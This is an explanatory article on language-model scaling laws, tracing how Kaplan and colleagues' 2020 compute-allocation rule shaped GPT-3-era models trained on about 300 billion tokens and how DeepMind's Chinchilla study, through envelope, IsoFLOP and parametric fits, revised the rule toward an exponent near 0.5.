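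In October 2020, a follow-up called *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* reported exponents close to 0.7 for images, video, mathematics problems and other kinds of data. The researchers made no correction for batch size this time, because it would have required further experiments on each kind of data, but they suggested the issue might be worth revisiting. The agreement with OpenAI's earlier exponent is weaker evidence than it looks, because the follow-up again counted only non-embedding parameters and could repeat any error that came from that choice.

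### Deriving the split

Kaplan and colleagues also derived the allocation from the fourth law, which let them check the exponent they had read from the runs. The three example runs below show the trade-off between model size and training steps. With the same batch size, they use equal compute because the number of steps falls by the same factor as model size rises. The losses come from the fitted law.

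| Parameters | Steps | Loss if training continued | Extra loss from stopping early | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100,000 | 2.80 | 0.05 | 2.86 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 2.35 | 0.31 | 2.65 |
| 10 billion | 1,000 | 1.97 | 1.76 | 3.72 |

The smallest model has almost finished learning and is too small to do better, while the largest has barely started. The paper's appendix derives the exact optimum as follows.

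1. The minimum compute is six operations per parameter for each of E_min tokens. Since E_min = B_crit × S_min, this gives C_min = 6 × N × B_crit × S_min.
2. Solving for the number of steps gives S_min = C_min / (6 × N × B_crit). Putting this into L(N, S) leaves an equation for the loss in terms of N and C_min, with the critical batch set by the loss itself.
3. At a fixed budget, making the model 1% larger lowers the first term of the loss by 0.076%. It also leaves 1% fewer steps, which raises the second term by 0.76%. (The critical batch depends only on the loss, which does not change at the minimum, so it drops out here.)
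4. The loss is lowest when the two changes cancel, which happens when the second term is 0.076/0.76, or one-tenth, of the first.
5. The compute-optimal run therefore ends at a loss about 10% above the level the model would reach if training continued.
6. Because the two terms keep this ratio at every budget, N, S_min and B_crit each follow a power law in the final loss. They grow as L^(−1/0.076), L^(−1/0.76) and L^(−1/0.21), and compute grows as their product.

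By these formulas, lowering the loss by 10% requires a model 4 times as large, a critical batch 1.65 times as large and 1.15 times as many steps, which together take 7.6 times as much compute. Most of the increase goes to model size because a large increase in N lowers the loss only as much as a small increase in steps.

The allocation exponent is the share of the growth in compute that goes to N, measured in logarithms. The rounded constants above give 0.68. Kaplan and colleagues predicted an exponent of 0.71, close to the 0.73 they had read from their runs. The agreement shows that the fourth law summarises the runs well, but it cannot reveal an error in the runs, because both of their exponents come from the same learning curves.

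The remaining growth was in batch size, with a fitted exponent of 0.24, and the number of steps, with an exponent of 0.03. A billion times more compute would call for a model over a million times larger and batches over a hundred times larger, but only about twice as many steps. This also had an engineering advantage, because a larger model or batch can be split across more chips, but steps must run one after another.

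The advice to stop early went against common practice. Researchers usually trained a model until it was close to its final loss, which Kaplan and colleagues took to mean within about 2%. They calculated that a model 2.7 times as large, stopped at 10% above its own final loss, would reach the same loss with 7.7 times fewer steps and 65% less compute.

The answer favours parameters even though the first two laws have a larger exponent for data (0.095) than for model size (0.076), which has puzzled readers. This is because the answer comes from the fourth law instead of the second. In the fourth law, ten times as many steps cut the extra loss by a factor of almost six, so further training soon brings little benefit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, instead attributes the result to the compute that extra tokens use. But under the 6ND rule, extra parameters use just as much, so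 this cannot favour either one.

The allocation exponent depends considerably on the choice of law. If a developer takes the third law, L(N, D), assumes one pass through the text and applies the balancing argument from Rosenfeld and colleagues, the optimal D grows as N^0.74 and the allocation exponent is about 0.58. Kaplan and colleagues did not make this calculation. They had fitted the third law to models that could train on the same text more than once, which weakens the calculation, but it shows that their own data could support an exponent much lower than 0.73.

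Noise made the effect of a suboptimal model size hard to see in individual runs. A model 2.2 times the optimal size needs 20% more compute to reach the same loss, which is equivalent to a loss about 0.9% higher at equal compute. At a loss of 3 nats, that is less than 0.03 nats. The researchers reported that runs with different random starting points varied by about 0.02 nats in one part of the paper and, for a small model, by 0.05 nats in another.

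### A contradiction near 10,000 PF-days

The allocation rule conflicts with the data law if both extend far enough. Kaplan and colleagues described the problem in their paper. With optimal allocation, the loss falls as

L(C_min) = (3.1×10^8 / C_min)^0.050.

Under the same rule, the number of training tokens grows only as C^0.26 or C^0.27. The loss cannot fall faster than D^−0.095 under the data law, or about C^−0.03. The predicted loss falls faster than that, so at some budget it must drop below the limit set by the data law.

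"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimates that the two loss curves cross at about 10^4 PF-days, for a model with around 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens of text and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. According to the paper, small changes to the exponents could move these values by a factor of ten in either direction. With its published constants, for example, the curves cross at about 11,000 PF-days if training uses very small batches, and at about 100,000 if it uses the critical batch size, which doubles the tokens.

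The overfitting rule raises the same problem. It requires the training text to grow as N^0.74, or C^0.54 along the recommended path, which is about twice the exponent at which the text actually grows on that path. Models scaled this way would eventually have too little data, even without repeating any text.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" says the most obvious interpretation is that the scaling laws break down at or before the crossing. It also conjectures that a model at that point may have learned everything that can reliably be learned from text, in which case 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss.

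"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" does not discuss whether the allocation rule itself might be wrong, although that would also resolve the contradiction. If tokens grew as C^0.5, the data law would let the loss fall as C^−0.048, almost exactly the rate in the compute law. The two rates match when tokens grow as C^0.53, which leaves an allocation exponent of 0.47. This only hints at an error in the allocation rule, because the compute law comes from the same runs as that rule, and the data law comes from a single model trained on repeated text. Still, a reader could have done this calculation in January 2020 from the published exponents alone.

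Kaplan and colleagues described the crossing as "still many orders of magnitude away" in compute and model size. That was true of their own experiments, whose plotted budgets ended at around 1 PF-day. But GPT-3, released later that year, used about 3,640 PF-days, within a factor of three of their estimate for the crossing. OpenAI's researchers also cautioned in the October follow-up that they had not yet trained models in the range where the rule calls for far fewer tokens than parameters.

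### Earlier results that pointed the other way

In their related work section, Kaplan and colleagues called the two Baidu papers on model and data size perhaps the closest to their own. They noted that Hestness and colleagues had found that data must grow faster than model size, whereas Kaplan's team found that it could grow more slowly. They did not explain the disagreement or report an experiment to investigate it.

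The Baidu researchers had asked a different question, and they had generally trained without regularization. The OpenAI researchers used dropout, a form of regularization that randomly disables parts of the network during training. They kept the dropout rate at 10% for all models and datasets, and acknowledged that not adjusting it could affect the result.

Komatsuzaki's paper was more relevant because he had also compared models at equal compute. Kaplan and colleagues cited it for "some parallels" with their findings on allocation, including the shape of the learning curves. They did not mention his recommendation of a fixed ratio of 5 tokens per parameter, which would make the amount of training text grow as fast as model size.

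### Learning rates and schedules

In an appendix, Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the learning rate schedule mattered. They trained a model with 3 million parameters under many different schedules, including cosine decay, linear decay and versions that fell faster or slower, over as many as 250,000 steps. The final losses differed about as much as those from repeated runs of the same schedule, so the team concluded that "the choice of learning rate schedule is mostly irrelevant".

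They said this conclusion held only if the learning rates summed over all steps were large enough and the schedule included a warm-up and a final decay to almost zero. In these tests they did not let the rate reach zero, because they had found that letting it reach zero tends to give "a fixed improvement" near the end of a run.

The schedule tests support a claim about complete runs, but the allocation rule depends on losses from incomplete ones. For a budget of 1 PF-day, the fits give a compute-optimal length of about 5,400 steps at minimum, or twice that at the critical batch size. At either point in a 250,000-step schedule, the learning rate has hardly begun to fall, so the model has not had the final decay that the researchers themselves required. If that decay would have lowered every model's loss by the same amount, the best model size would be unchanged, but if it would have helped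 some sizes more than others, the exponent would be wrong. The schedule tests could not distinguish between these cases because they used one model size and did not match the schedule length to shorter runs.

Kaplan and colleagues also cautioned that, although they had tuned the learning rate, they might have missed another setting with an important effect on scaling, such as momentum or the scale of the initial parameters. They added that the best learning rate depends on how long training will last. A model trained almost to convergence may need a low rate to remain stable, while a shorter run may be able to use a higher one. They had not tried higher rates in runs that stopped before convergence, although they recommended such runs in their allocation rule. For the 3-million-parameter model, a 10,000-step run at a higher rate would have taken less than 0.01 PF-days.

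## 2020 and 2021: large models trained on about 300 billion tokens

OpenAI used its scaling laws to help plan GPT-3, which it described in May 2020, four months after publishing the laws. GPT-3 was more than 100 times the size of the largest model in the scaling-law study. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that the earlier analysis had led them to train "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". In their list of contributions, they credited Kaplan and McCandlish with using the scaling laws to help "guide model and data scaling decisions".

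Over the next 20 months, other developers trained models with up to 530 billion parameters on no more tokens than GPT-3. The common explanation that they were following OpenAI's formula is only partly true, because the formula called for even larger models and even fewer tokens.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-3

RoBERTa-Large, a typical model of the time, had 355 million parameters and processed 2 trillion tokens. The largest version of Google's T5 had 11 billion parameters and processed 1 trillion. OpenAI's 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 took about as much compute to train as RoBERTa-Large, but it had more than seven times as many parameters and processed 15% as many tokens.

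OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The smallest model had 2,400 tokens per parameter, the 13-billion-parameter model had 23, and the largest had 1.7. The allocation rule cannot have set the smaller sizes, because for the smallest model's budget of 2.6 PF-days it would have given about 2.6 billion parameters, roughly 20 times as many as the model had. Brown and colleagues trained a range of sizes to test whether loss and performance on language tasks improved smoothly as models grew.

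The loss improved smoothly, following the earlier power law in compute for another factor of 100 with at most a slight departure. This made the scaling laws look reliable, but it tested only their forecast of the loss. Because every model was trained on the same number of tokens, the results could not show whether a smaller model trained on more text would have made better use of GPT-3's compute budget.

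OpenAI had prepared about 500 billion tokens of text, more than it used for training. The largest part was a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Training used less than half of that copy but went through some smaller collections, such as Wikipedia, about three times.

### The same exponent for images, video and mathematics

In October 2020, OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, which seemed to confirm its allocation rule. Tom Henighan and colleagues trained transformers on images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics problems. In each case, they fitted the loss with a power law plus a constant for the irreducible loss, then estimated how the best model size grew with compute.

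The allocation exponent was between 0.64 and 0.75 in all nine experiments. Images at different resolutions covered that whole range, while the exponent was 0.71 for video and 0.69 for mathematics. The researchers had not expected such different kinds of data to give nearly the same exponent. They concluded that training data should grow as roughly the 0.4 power of model size, and no faster than the 0.67 power, even allowing for errors. They acknowledged that this ran "somewhat counter to conventional wisdom".

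These experiments shared much of their method with the January study, so the nine results were not fully independent confirmations of it. Henighan and colleagues again used learning curves from models of different sizes to find the lowest loss at each budget. If the learning rate was still falling at those points, the losses would have had the same bias as in the language experiments. The team also did not measure language again, and took the value of 0.73 that they plotted for it from Kaplan and colleagues.

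Another weakness of the comparison was that the language exponent of 0.73 had been corrected for batch size, while the nine new exponents had not. Without the correction, the language exponent was 0.88, well outside the range of 0.64 to 0.75. Henighan and colleagues argued that the correction should be small for large models, and they may have been right. But correcting the new exponents would probably have lowered them, as it had lowered the language exponent, so the close agreement at 0.7 depended partly on comparing different quantities.

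### The models that followed GPT-3

The table gives the size and training data of GPT-3 and four later models. The compute figures are calculated as 6ND, except for Gopher's, which is Hoffmann and colleagues' figure of 5.76×10^23 FLOPs, about 14% more than 6ND gives.

| Model | Developer | Date of paper | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute, PF-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
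| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3,640 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3,710 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 6,670 |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | January 2022 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 9,940 |
| LaMDA | Google | January 2022 | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 1,600 |

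Jurassic-1 is the clearest case of copying GPT-3. In *Jurassic-1*, Lieber, Sharir and colleagues (2021) described a model designed as a counterpart to GPT-3. They used the same learning rate, batch size and number of training tokens, and tried to reproduce part of GPT-3's mix of text. But they used 76 layers instead of 96, based on a theory about the best depth for a given model size, and built a vocabulary of about 256,000 entries, five times as large as GPT-3's.

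The larger vocabulary included whole phrases, so the same text took 28% fewer tokens. Jurassic-1's 300 billion tokens therefore held as much English text as roughly 420 billion of GPT-3's. Lieber and colleagues kept the number of tokens the same as GPT-3's, although about 216 billion would have been enough to match the amount of text.

DeepMind trained Gopher and five smaller models, the smallest with 44 million parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) gave no reason for that number in its section on training. It cited Kaplan and colleagues for the power law between loss and model size, and GPT-3 as evidence that the predicted gains were real.

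DeepMind trained Gopher on 12.8% of MassiveText, its dataset of about 2.35 trillion tokens. About half of each training batch came from MassiveWeb, a collection of web pages with 506 billion tokens. With the same mix of sources, DeepMind could have trained on about a trillion tokens before repeating any of the large collections, although it had already repeated parts of Wikipedia when training Gopher.

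Microsoft and NVIDIA were more explicit about pursuing size. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) wrote that earlier gains from larger models had motivated them, and that their work "continues the trend of large-scale language modeling". They aimed to get about 150 billion tokens from two snapshots of Common Crawl, whereas OpenAI had used 41 monthly snapshots. Their full dataset held about 340 billion tokens.

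Hoffmann and colleagues are the source for the training token totals of 270 billion for MT-NLG and 168 billion for LaMDA. The MT-NLG total agrees with the number of passes that Smith and colleagues reported for each part of their dataset. The LaMDA row is the least certain because its ratio and compute both depend on a second-hand token count. *LaMDA* (2022) cites the January 2020 paper, but the citation alone does not show that Google used it to choose the model's size.

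### Whether these models followed the formula

The 2020 allocation rule gives the best model size as

N_opt = 1.3×10^9 × C_min^0.73,

where C_min is the compute in PF-days after correcting for batch size. If the correction is negligible, GPT-3's budget of 3,640 PF-days gives 1.3×10^9 × 398, or 517 billion parameters. At the critical batch size, the correction halves the compute to 1,820 PF-days, which gives 312 billion.

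The correct value for GPT-3 is closer to the upper end. OpenAI's fitted curve gives a loss of about 1.73 nats at GPT-3's compute budget, and at that loss the 2020 formula gives a critical batch size of about 15 million tokens. OpenAI trained the largest model with batches of 3.2 million tokens, so the correction divides the compute by only 1.2, and the recommended model has about 450 billion parameters.

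The table compares the actual models with the formula. All the sizes and token counts are in billions.

| Model | Actual parameters | Formula, half the compute | Formula, all the compute | Actual tokens | Tokens implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 312 | 517 | 300 | 101 to 168 |
| Gopher | 280 | 485 | 804 | 300 | 119 to 198 |
| MT-NLG | 530 | 649 | 1,076 | 270 | 133 to 220 |

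By the 2020 formula, all three models, along with Jurassic-1 and LaMDA, were too small and were trained on too much text. Under that formula, 300 billion tokens is not optimal until training compute reaches somewhere between 31,000 and 200,000 PF-days, or 9 to 55 times what OpenAI used for GPT-3.

Developers also increased model size faster than the formula recommended. Between GPT-3 and MT-NLG, compute rose by a factor of 2.7. Under the formula, parameters should have grown by a factor of 2.1 and tokens by a factor of 1.3. Instead, parameters tripled and tokens fell by 10%. Keeping tokens constant as compute grows is equivalent to an allocation exponent of 1, higher even than OpenAI's 0.73.

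Kaplan and colleagues offered one explanation for models below the recommended size when they noted that researchers usually train smaller models for longer than is efficient "because of hardware constraints". Memory was a serious constraint for models this large. Smith and colleagues calculated that training takes 20 bytes of memory per parameter, or more than 10 terabytes for MT-NLG. By the same calculation, a 450-billion-parameter GPT-3 would have needed 9 terabytes instead of 3.5, not counting the intermediate results of each training step.

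Another reason to choose a smaller model is that it takes less compute to run after training. The allocation rule counts only training compute. Henighan and colleagues said in a footnote that the best size may be somewhat smaller when a developer counts both.

However, the 2020 paper also supports a much smaller GPT-3. Its fourth law predicts the loss from model size and the number of training steps. With the published constants and GPT-3's corrected budget of about 3,000 PF-days, the predicted loss is lowest at about 140 billion parameters. At GPT-3's actual size of 175 billion, it is almost the same, about 1.77 nats, but it rises to 1.82 at 450 billion. By this calculation, OpenAI chose nearly the right size for GPT-3. The same method gives about 200 billion parameters for Gopher, so its actual 280 billion would be too many.

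The fourth law and the allocation rule come from the same experiments, but they differ by a factor of two at 1 PF-day, and their slightly different exponents widen the gap to more than a factor of three at GPT-3's budget. Brown and colleagues do not include the calculation that led to 175 billion parameters when they describe the models, so either fit could have influenced the choice.

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that many developers had trained on about 300 billion tokens because they followed both Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws and GPT-3's training setup. There is strong evidence that the scaling laws influenced OpenAI, whose researchers said they had used them. Elsewhere, the laws encouraged developers to spend extra compute on larger models, but the number 300 billion came from GPT-3.

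### Doubts before March 2022

OpenAI itself published an early reason to doubt the allocation rule. Henighan and colleagues returned to the contradiction between the compute and data laws, using small images to study it. They found that if the exponent for the best model size changed by only 5%, the predicted crossing point moved a long way. They also suggested how the contradiction might resolve:

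1. The data law gives the lowest loss that a model can reach with a fixed amount of data, after as many passes as it needs. A model that sees the data only once usually ends with a higher loss.
2. Larger models learn more from each example, so their single-pass learning curves come closer to the limit set by the data law.
3. Eventually the curves may reach that limit. More passes through the same data would then bring no benefit, and the loss could fall no faster than the data law allows.
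4. Beyond this point, the relative growth of model size and data "may eventually change", and the trends for overfitting might determine the new balance.

The researchers did not calculate the new exponent. The overfitting trend from January 2020 would make it about 0.58, much closer to DeepMind's later value than to 0.73. But they presented the idea as a hypothesis about larger models and still recommended the higher exponent for current ones.

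By January 2022, developers were using enough training compute for this to matter. MT-NLG's training compute almost equalled the 2020 estimate of where the crossing would occur, 10,000 PF-days, and the model was trained on only about half as many tokens as it had parameters.

The 2020 data law predicts that a model trained on 300 billion tokens will have a loss of at least 1.64 nats, however large it is. GPT-3's fitted loss was about 1.73, so a larger model trained on the same amount of text could have lowered it by only about 0.1 nats. With four times as much text, the limit would have fallen to 1.44. These limits are approximate because they extend the law to about 13 and 52 times the text in the original experiments, and GPT-3's mix of text was slightly different. But OpenAI had plotted GPT-3's learning curves against the law's limit in October 2020, and the curves for larger models came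 closer to it.

Another hint came in 2021, when researchers at DeepMind built models that could look up passages in a large database while predicting text. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that this effectively increased the amount of text seen in training by about ten times. They took the method's success as a sign that performance might depend more on data than researchers had thought, though researchers may not have interpreted it that way in 2021.

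Informal discussion offers weaker evidence, mainly of what people expected. When AI21 Labs released Jurassic-1 in August 2021, the forum post *New GPT-3 competitor* remarked that it was barely larger than GPT-3. Earlier trends had suggested that any successor would have at least ten times as many parameters. The post expressed surprise at the number of parameters, which was not an objection to the ratio of tokens to parameters.

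Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud, Arthur Mensch and Laurent Sifre shared equal credit for the March 2022 study that overturned the 2020 rule. All four had helped to build Gopher, one of the models that followed GPT-3's token count, and had co-written its December 2021 paper. The new study involved more than 400 training runs and appeared less than four months after that paper, so they had presumably begun to question the rule before they published Gopher.

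## March 2022: DeepMind's new measurement and Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, ranging from about 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and more than 400 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best model size for a given compute budget. All three indicated that model size should grow as compute raised to a power close to 0.5, well below OpenAI's 0.73. To test this at full scale, they trained Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on 4.7 times as much text. Chinchilla took about as much compute to train as Gopher and beat it on almost every benchmark.

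### The training runs

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind chose the length of each run in advance and matched the learning-rate schedule to it. The rate fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their main runs, which Hoffmann and colleagues believed made short runs perform worse than they could have.

Most of DeepMind's models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million. DeepMind also included the embedding tables when counting both parameters and compute.

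None of the runs used up the dataset, so the models were almost always trained on text they had not seen before. The researchers could therefore use the smoothed training loss to estimate the loss on new text. Their measurements were less noisy than OpenAI's. Five models with 1.1 billion parameters, trained on different random subsets of the text, ended with an average loss of 2.488 nats and a standard deviation of less than 0.003. OpenAI had reported differences of 0.02 nats or more between repeated runs.

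### The lower envelope of the training curves

The envelope method resembles what Kaplan and colleagues had done, but with several schedules for each model size.

1. The researchers took a range of model sizes, from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, and trained each one four times. The four runs had different lengths, and the longest was 16 times the shortest.
2. They smoothed the loss curve of each run and interpolated between the measurements, which gave them a loss for any amount of compute the run had passed through.
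3. They chose 1,500 compute budgets, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. At each one, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and the number of tokens it had processed so far. On a plot of loss against compute, these points trace the lower edge, or envelope, of all the curves.
4. They plotted the winning model sizes and token counts against compute on logarithmic axes and fitted a straight line to each.

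Both lines had a slope of 0.50. At every compute budget, the point with the lowest loss came from the last 15% of its training run, when the learning rate had almost finished falling.

Four training lengths per model size is still a coarse grid. If the lengths were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each was about 2.5 times the one before. At many budgets, a given model size therefore had no run that was close to finishing, which put some sizes at a disadvantage in the comparison.

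### IsoFLOP curves

The IsoFLOP method avoids this problem by comparing only finished runs. The researchers fixed nine compute budgets: 6×10^18, 10^19, 3×10^19, 6×10^19, 10^20, 3×10^20, 6×10^20, 10^21 and 3×10^21 FLOPs. At each budget they trained models of many sizes, up to 16 billion parameters, each on as many tokens as the budget allowed. The learning rate reached its lowest value at the end of every run.

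The table shows how this works at 10^20 FLOPs. The token counts follow from the 6ND rule, and the losses come from the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues later fitted to their results.

| Parameters | Tokens | Calculated loss |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 56 billion | 2.63 |
| 1 billion | 17 billion | 2.61 |
| 3 billion | 5.6 billion | 2.70 |

The losses at each budget form a valley when plotted against model size. The researchers trained models on both sides of the lowest point, fitted a parabola to the losses, and took the bottom of the parabola as the best size for that budget. A straight line through the nine best sizes, plotted against budget on logarithmic axes, had a slope of 0.49, and the matching line for tokens had a slope of 0.51.

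The IsoFLOP method is the easiest of the three to trust because it measures the best allocation directly and makes few assumptions about the shape of the loss, but it produces only nine points. The researchers estimated the uncertainty by repeating the fit 100 times on random samples of 80% of the data, and the middle 80% of the exponents ran from 0.462 to 0.534. This range is wide, but OpenAI's exponent of 0.73 is far outside it.

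Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the IsoFLOP analysis on two other datasets, using four compute budgets for each. The exponent was 0.50 for C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and 0.53 for computer code from GitHub. The result therefore did not depend on DeepMind's mix of text.

### One formula for every run

For the parametric method, the researchers took the final losses from both sets of experiments and fitted them all with a single equation:

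L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

DeepMind's equation has the same form as the one Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted in 2019, with an irreducible loss and separate penalties for limited model size and limited data. The DeepMind researchers interpreted the irreducible loss as the unpredictability of the text itself.

They looked for the constants that made the predicted losses match the measured ones most closely on a logarithmic scale. To score each set of constants they used the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few odd runs can't dominate the fit. Because a search of this kind can settle on a poor solution, they started it from 4,500 different combinations of constants and kept the best result. The published fit is

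L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

In theory, both exponents might be as high as 0.5 under favourable conditions. The measured values are lower, so adding parameters or text helps less than it would in the simplest theoretical cases. The researchers suggested that future training methods aim to raise these exponents.

### Deriving the best split

The fitted equation has an exact solution for the best model size N and number of tokens D, given a compute budget C.

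1. The balance condition that Rosenfeld and colleagues had found applies here too. At the lowest loss for a fixed budget, α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β.
2. Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives N_opt = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).
3. Since N × D must equal C/6, the best number of tokens is D_opt = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)).

The allocation exponent is β/(α+β). With the published constants, it is 0.28/0.62, or 0.45, and G is 1.34. For Gopher's budget of 5.76×10^23 FLOPs, C/6 is 9.6×10^22, and the formula gives a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 3.0 trillion tokens.

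The paper, however, gives an exponent of 0.46 and an optimum of 40 billion parameters. The discrepancy comes from rounding. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found more precise constants in comments that the DeepMind researchers had left in their paper's source files. With the precise exponents, 0.3392 for model size and 0.2849 for data, the formula gives 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens. Changing the data exponent by 0.005 and the size exponent by less than 0.001 moves the best model size by a quarter.

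The table compares the three methods at Gopher's budget. The token count for the parametric method is calculated from the precise constants. Hoffmann and colleagues reported the other sizes and token counts.

| Method | Allocation exponent | Middle 80% of estimates | Best model size | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 22 |
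| IsoFLOP | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 | 63 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 |
| Parametric | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 60 |

The envelope and IsoFLOP methods agree, which is good evidence because they used different runs and found the optimum in different ways. The parametric method adds less independent support because it reuses the final losses from both. Besiroglu and colleagues later traced its suspiciously narrow range of estimates to a fault in the fitting procedure.

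### The predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla

The published equation also gives a loss for any model. For Gopher, N^0.34 is about 7,800, so the size term is 406.4/7,800, or 0.052 nats. D^0.28 is about 1,635, so the data term is 410.7/1,635, or 0.251 nats. The same calculation for Chinchilla gives a size term of 0.083 and a data term of 0.163.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
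| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Irreducible loss | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Loss from limited model size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted total | 1.993 | 1.937 |

The data term is the larger of the two in both Gopher and Chinchilla, but its share is much greater in Gopher, where it makes up 83% of the loss that could in principle be removed. Making the model four times smaller adds 0.031 nats to the loss, and training it on 4.7 times as much text removes 0.088, for a net reduction of 0.057 nats.

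By the balance condition, the best split makes the data term 0.34/0.28, or about 1.2, times the size term. It is 4.8 times as large in Gopher and still twice as large in Chinchilla, so according to this equation Chinchilla should have been smaller too. But the equation's optimum, with 32 billion parameters, has a predicted loss of 1.931, only 0.006 below Chinchilla's.

The equation also gives a lower limit on the loss achievable with Gopher's 300 billion training tokens. As the number of parameters goes to infinity, the size term vanishes and the loss approaches 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's. With the more precise constants, however, the limit is 1.914 and Chinchilla's loss is 1.921, which reverses the order. With either set of constants, no model trained on 300 billion tokens could have matched Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, unless it was enormous.

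### Curvature at high compute

All three methods assume that the best model size follows a power law in compute, but the researchers noticed that the relationship curves on logarithmic axes. When they divided the points on the envelope into thirds by compute and fitted a separate line to each third, the lines had different slopes. At high compute budgets, the best model size grew more slowly than it did overall.

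If the curve bends this way, a study of small models will overestimate how large the biggest models should be, because it extrapolates from the steep part of the curve. This was one reason the researchers included models of up to 16 billion parameters. It also suggested a second source of error in OpenAI's estimate, besides the learning-rate schedule.

Hoffmann and colleagues did not correct for the bend in their projections. They wrote that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models, and left the question for later work. This was a real risk because Gopher's compute budget was 192 times their largest IsoFLOP budget of 3×10^21 FLOPs. Over that distance, an error of 0.05 in the exponent changes the recommended model size by 30%. The difference between their exponent of 0.50 and OpenAI's 0.73 changes it by a factor of 3.3, so the bend is a modest concern compared with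 the disagreement with OpenAI.

The researchers thought the bend also explained why the parametric method recommended smaller models than the other methods did. The equation fitted the low-compute runs relatively poorly, so the Huber loss gave them less weight as outliers. That made the fit depend more on the high-compute runs, where the best models were smaller than the trend predicted. The explanation was plausible, but when Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the equation to data they had extracted from one of the paper's plots, they got about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods.

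### A direct test at 10^21 FLOPs

A developer could have compared the two sets of laws before training Chinchilla, using much less compute. Hoffmann and colleagues made this comparison with two models, each with a budget of 10^21 FLOPs, or 11.6 PF-days.

For that budget, DeepMind's researchers calculated that the 2020 rule gave an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters and their envelope method gave 2.86 billion. They trained models of 4.74 billion and 2.80 billion parameters, the closest practical sizes. Both models had the same batch size (0.5 million tokens), peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width, and the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak in each. By the 6ND rule, the larger model trained on about 35 billion tokens and the smaller one on about 60 billion.

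The smaller model finished with a lower loss. The fitted equation predicts a gap of about 0.02 nats, which is small but several times the variation between DeepMind's repeated runs.

The comparison used a model size favorable to the 2020 rule. The formula gives 4.68 billion parameters if only half the compute counts, as it would at the critical batch size. If all of it counts, the formula gives about 7.8 billion, and a model that large would presumably have done worse.

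The two runs differed almost only in how they divided the budget, so this is the cleanest evidence in the paper that the 2020 rule recommended models that were too large. But 10^21 FLOPs was already one of the nine IsoFLOP budgets, so the test could not show whether the new laws would hold at budgets hundreds of times larger.

### Chinchilla

The methods gave an optimal size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget. DeepMind chose 70 billion, citing data supply and computational efficiency. A 40-billion-parameter model would have needed about 2.4 trillion tokens. With Chinchilla's data mix, that would have meant about two passes through MassiveWeb, its largest source. Even with 1.4 trillion tokens, Chinchilla's training made 1.24 passes through MassiveWeb and 3.4 through Wikipedia.

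Chinchilla has 80 layers, like Gopher, but its vectors are half as long, at 8,192 numbers instead of 16,384. DeepMind trained it with batches half the size of Gopher's, starting at 1.5 million tokens and doubling to 3 million midway. With 4.7 times as many tokens and half the batch size, Chinchilla needed about nine times as many training steps. Each step took much less computation, but the steps had to run one after another.

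By the 6ND rule, training took 5.04×10^23 FLOPs for Gopher and 5.88×10^23 for Chinchilla, or 17% more. The paper uses Rae and colleagues' figure for Gopher, 5.76×10^23, for both models, though its appendix gives 6.3×10^23 from a fuller count. Even if Chinchilla did use 17% more compute, the fitted equation suggests that this would lower its loss by only about 0.006 nats, a tenth of the predicted gap between the two models.

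The table gives accuracy on some of the benchmarks, in percent. A dash marks results that are missing from the paper or described there as not comparable.

| Benchmark | Task | Chinchilla | Gopher | GPT-3 | MT-NLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6 | 60.0 | 43.9 | – |
| BIG-bench | 62 varied tasks | 65.1 | 54.4 | – | – |
| RACE-h | Reading comprehension | 82.3 | 71.6 | – | – |
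| TriviaQA, 64 examples | General knowledge | 72.3 | 61.3 | 71.2 | – |
| LAMBADA | Predicting a passage's last word | 77.4 | 74.5 | 76.2 | 76.6 |
| Winogrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 74.9 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 73.0 |
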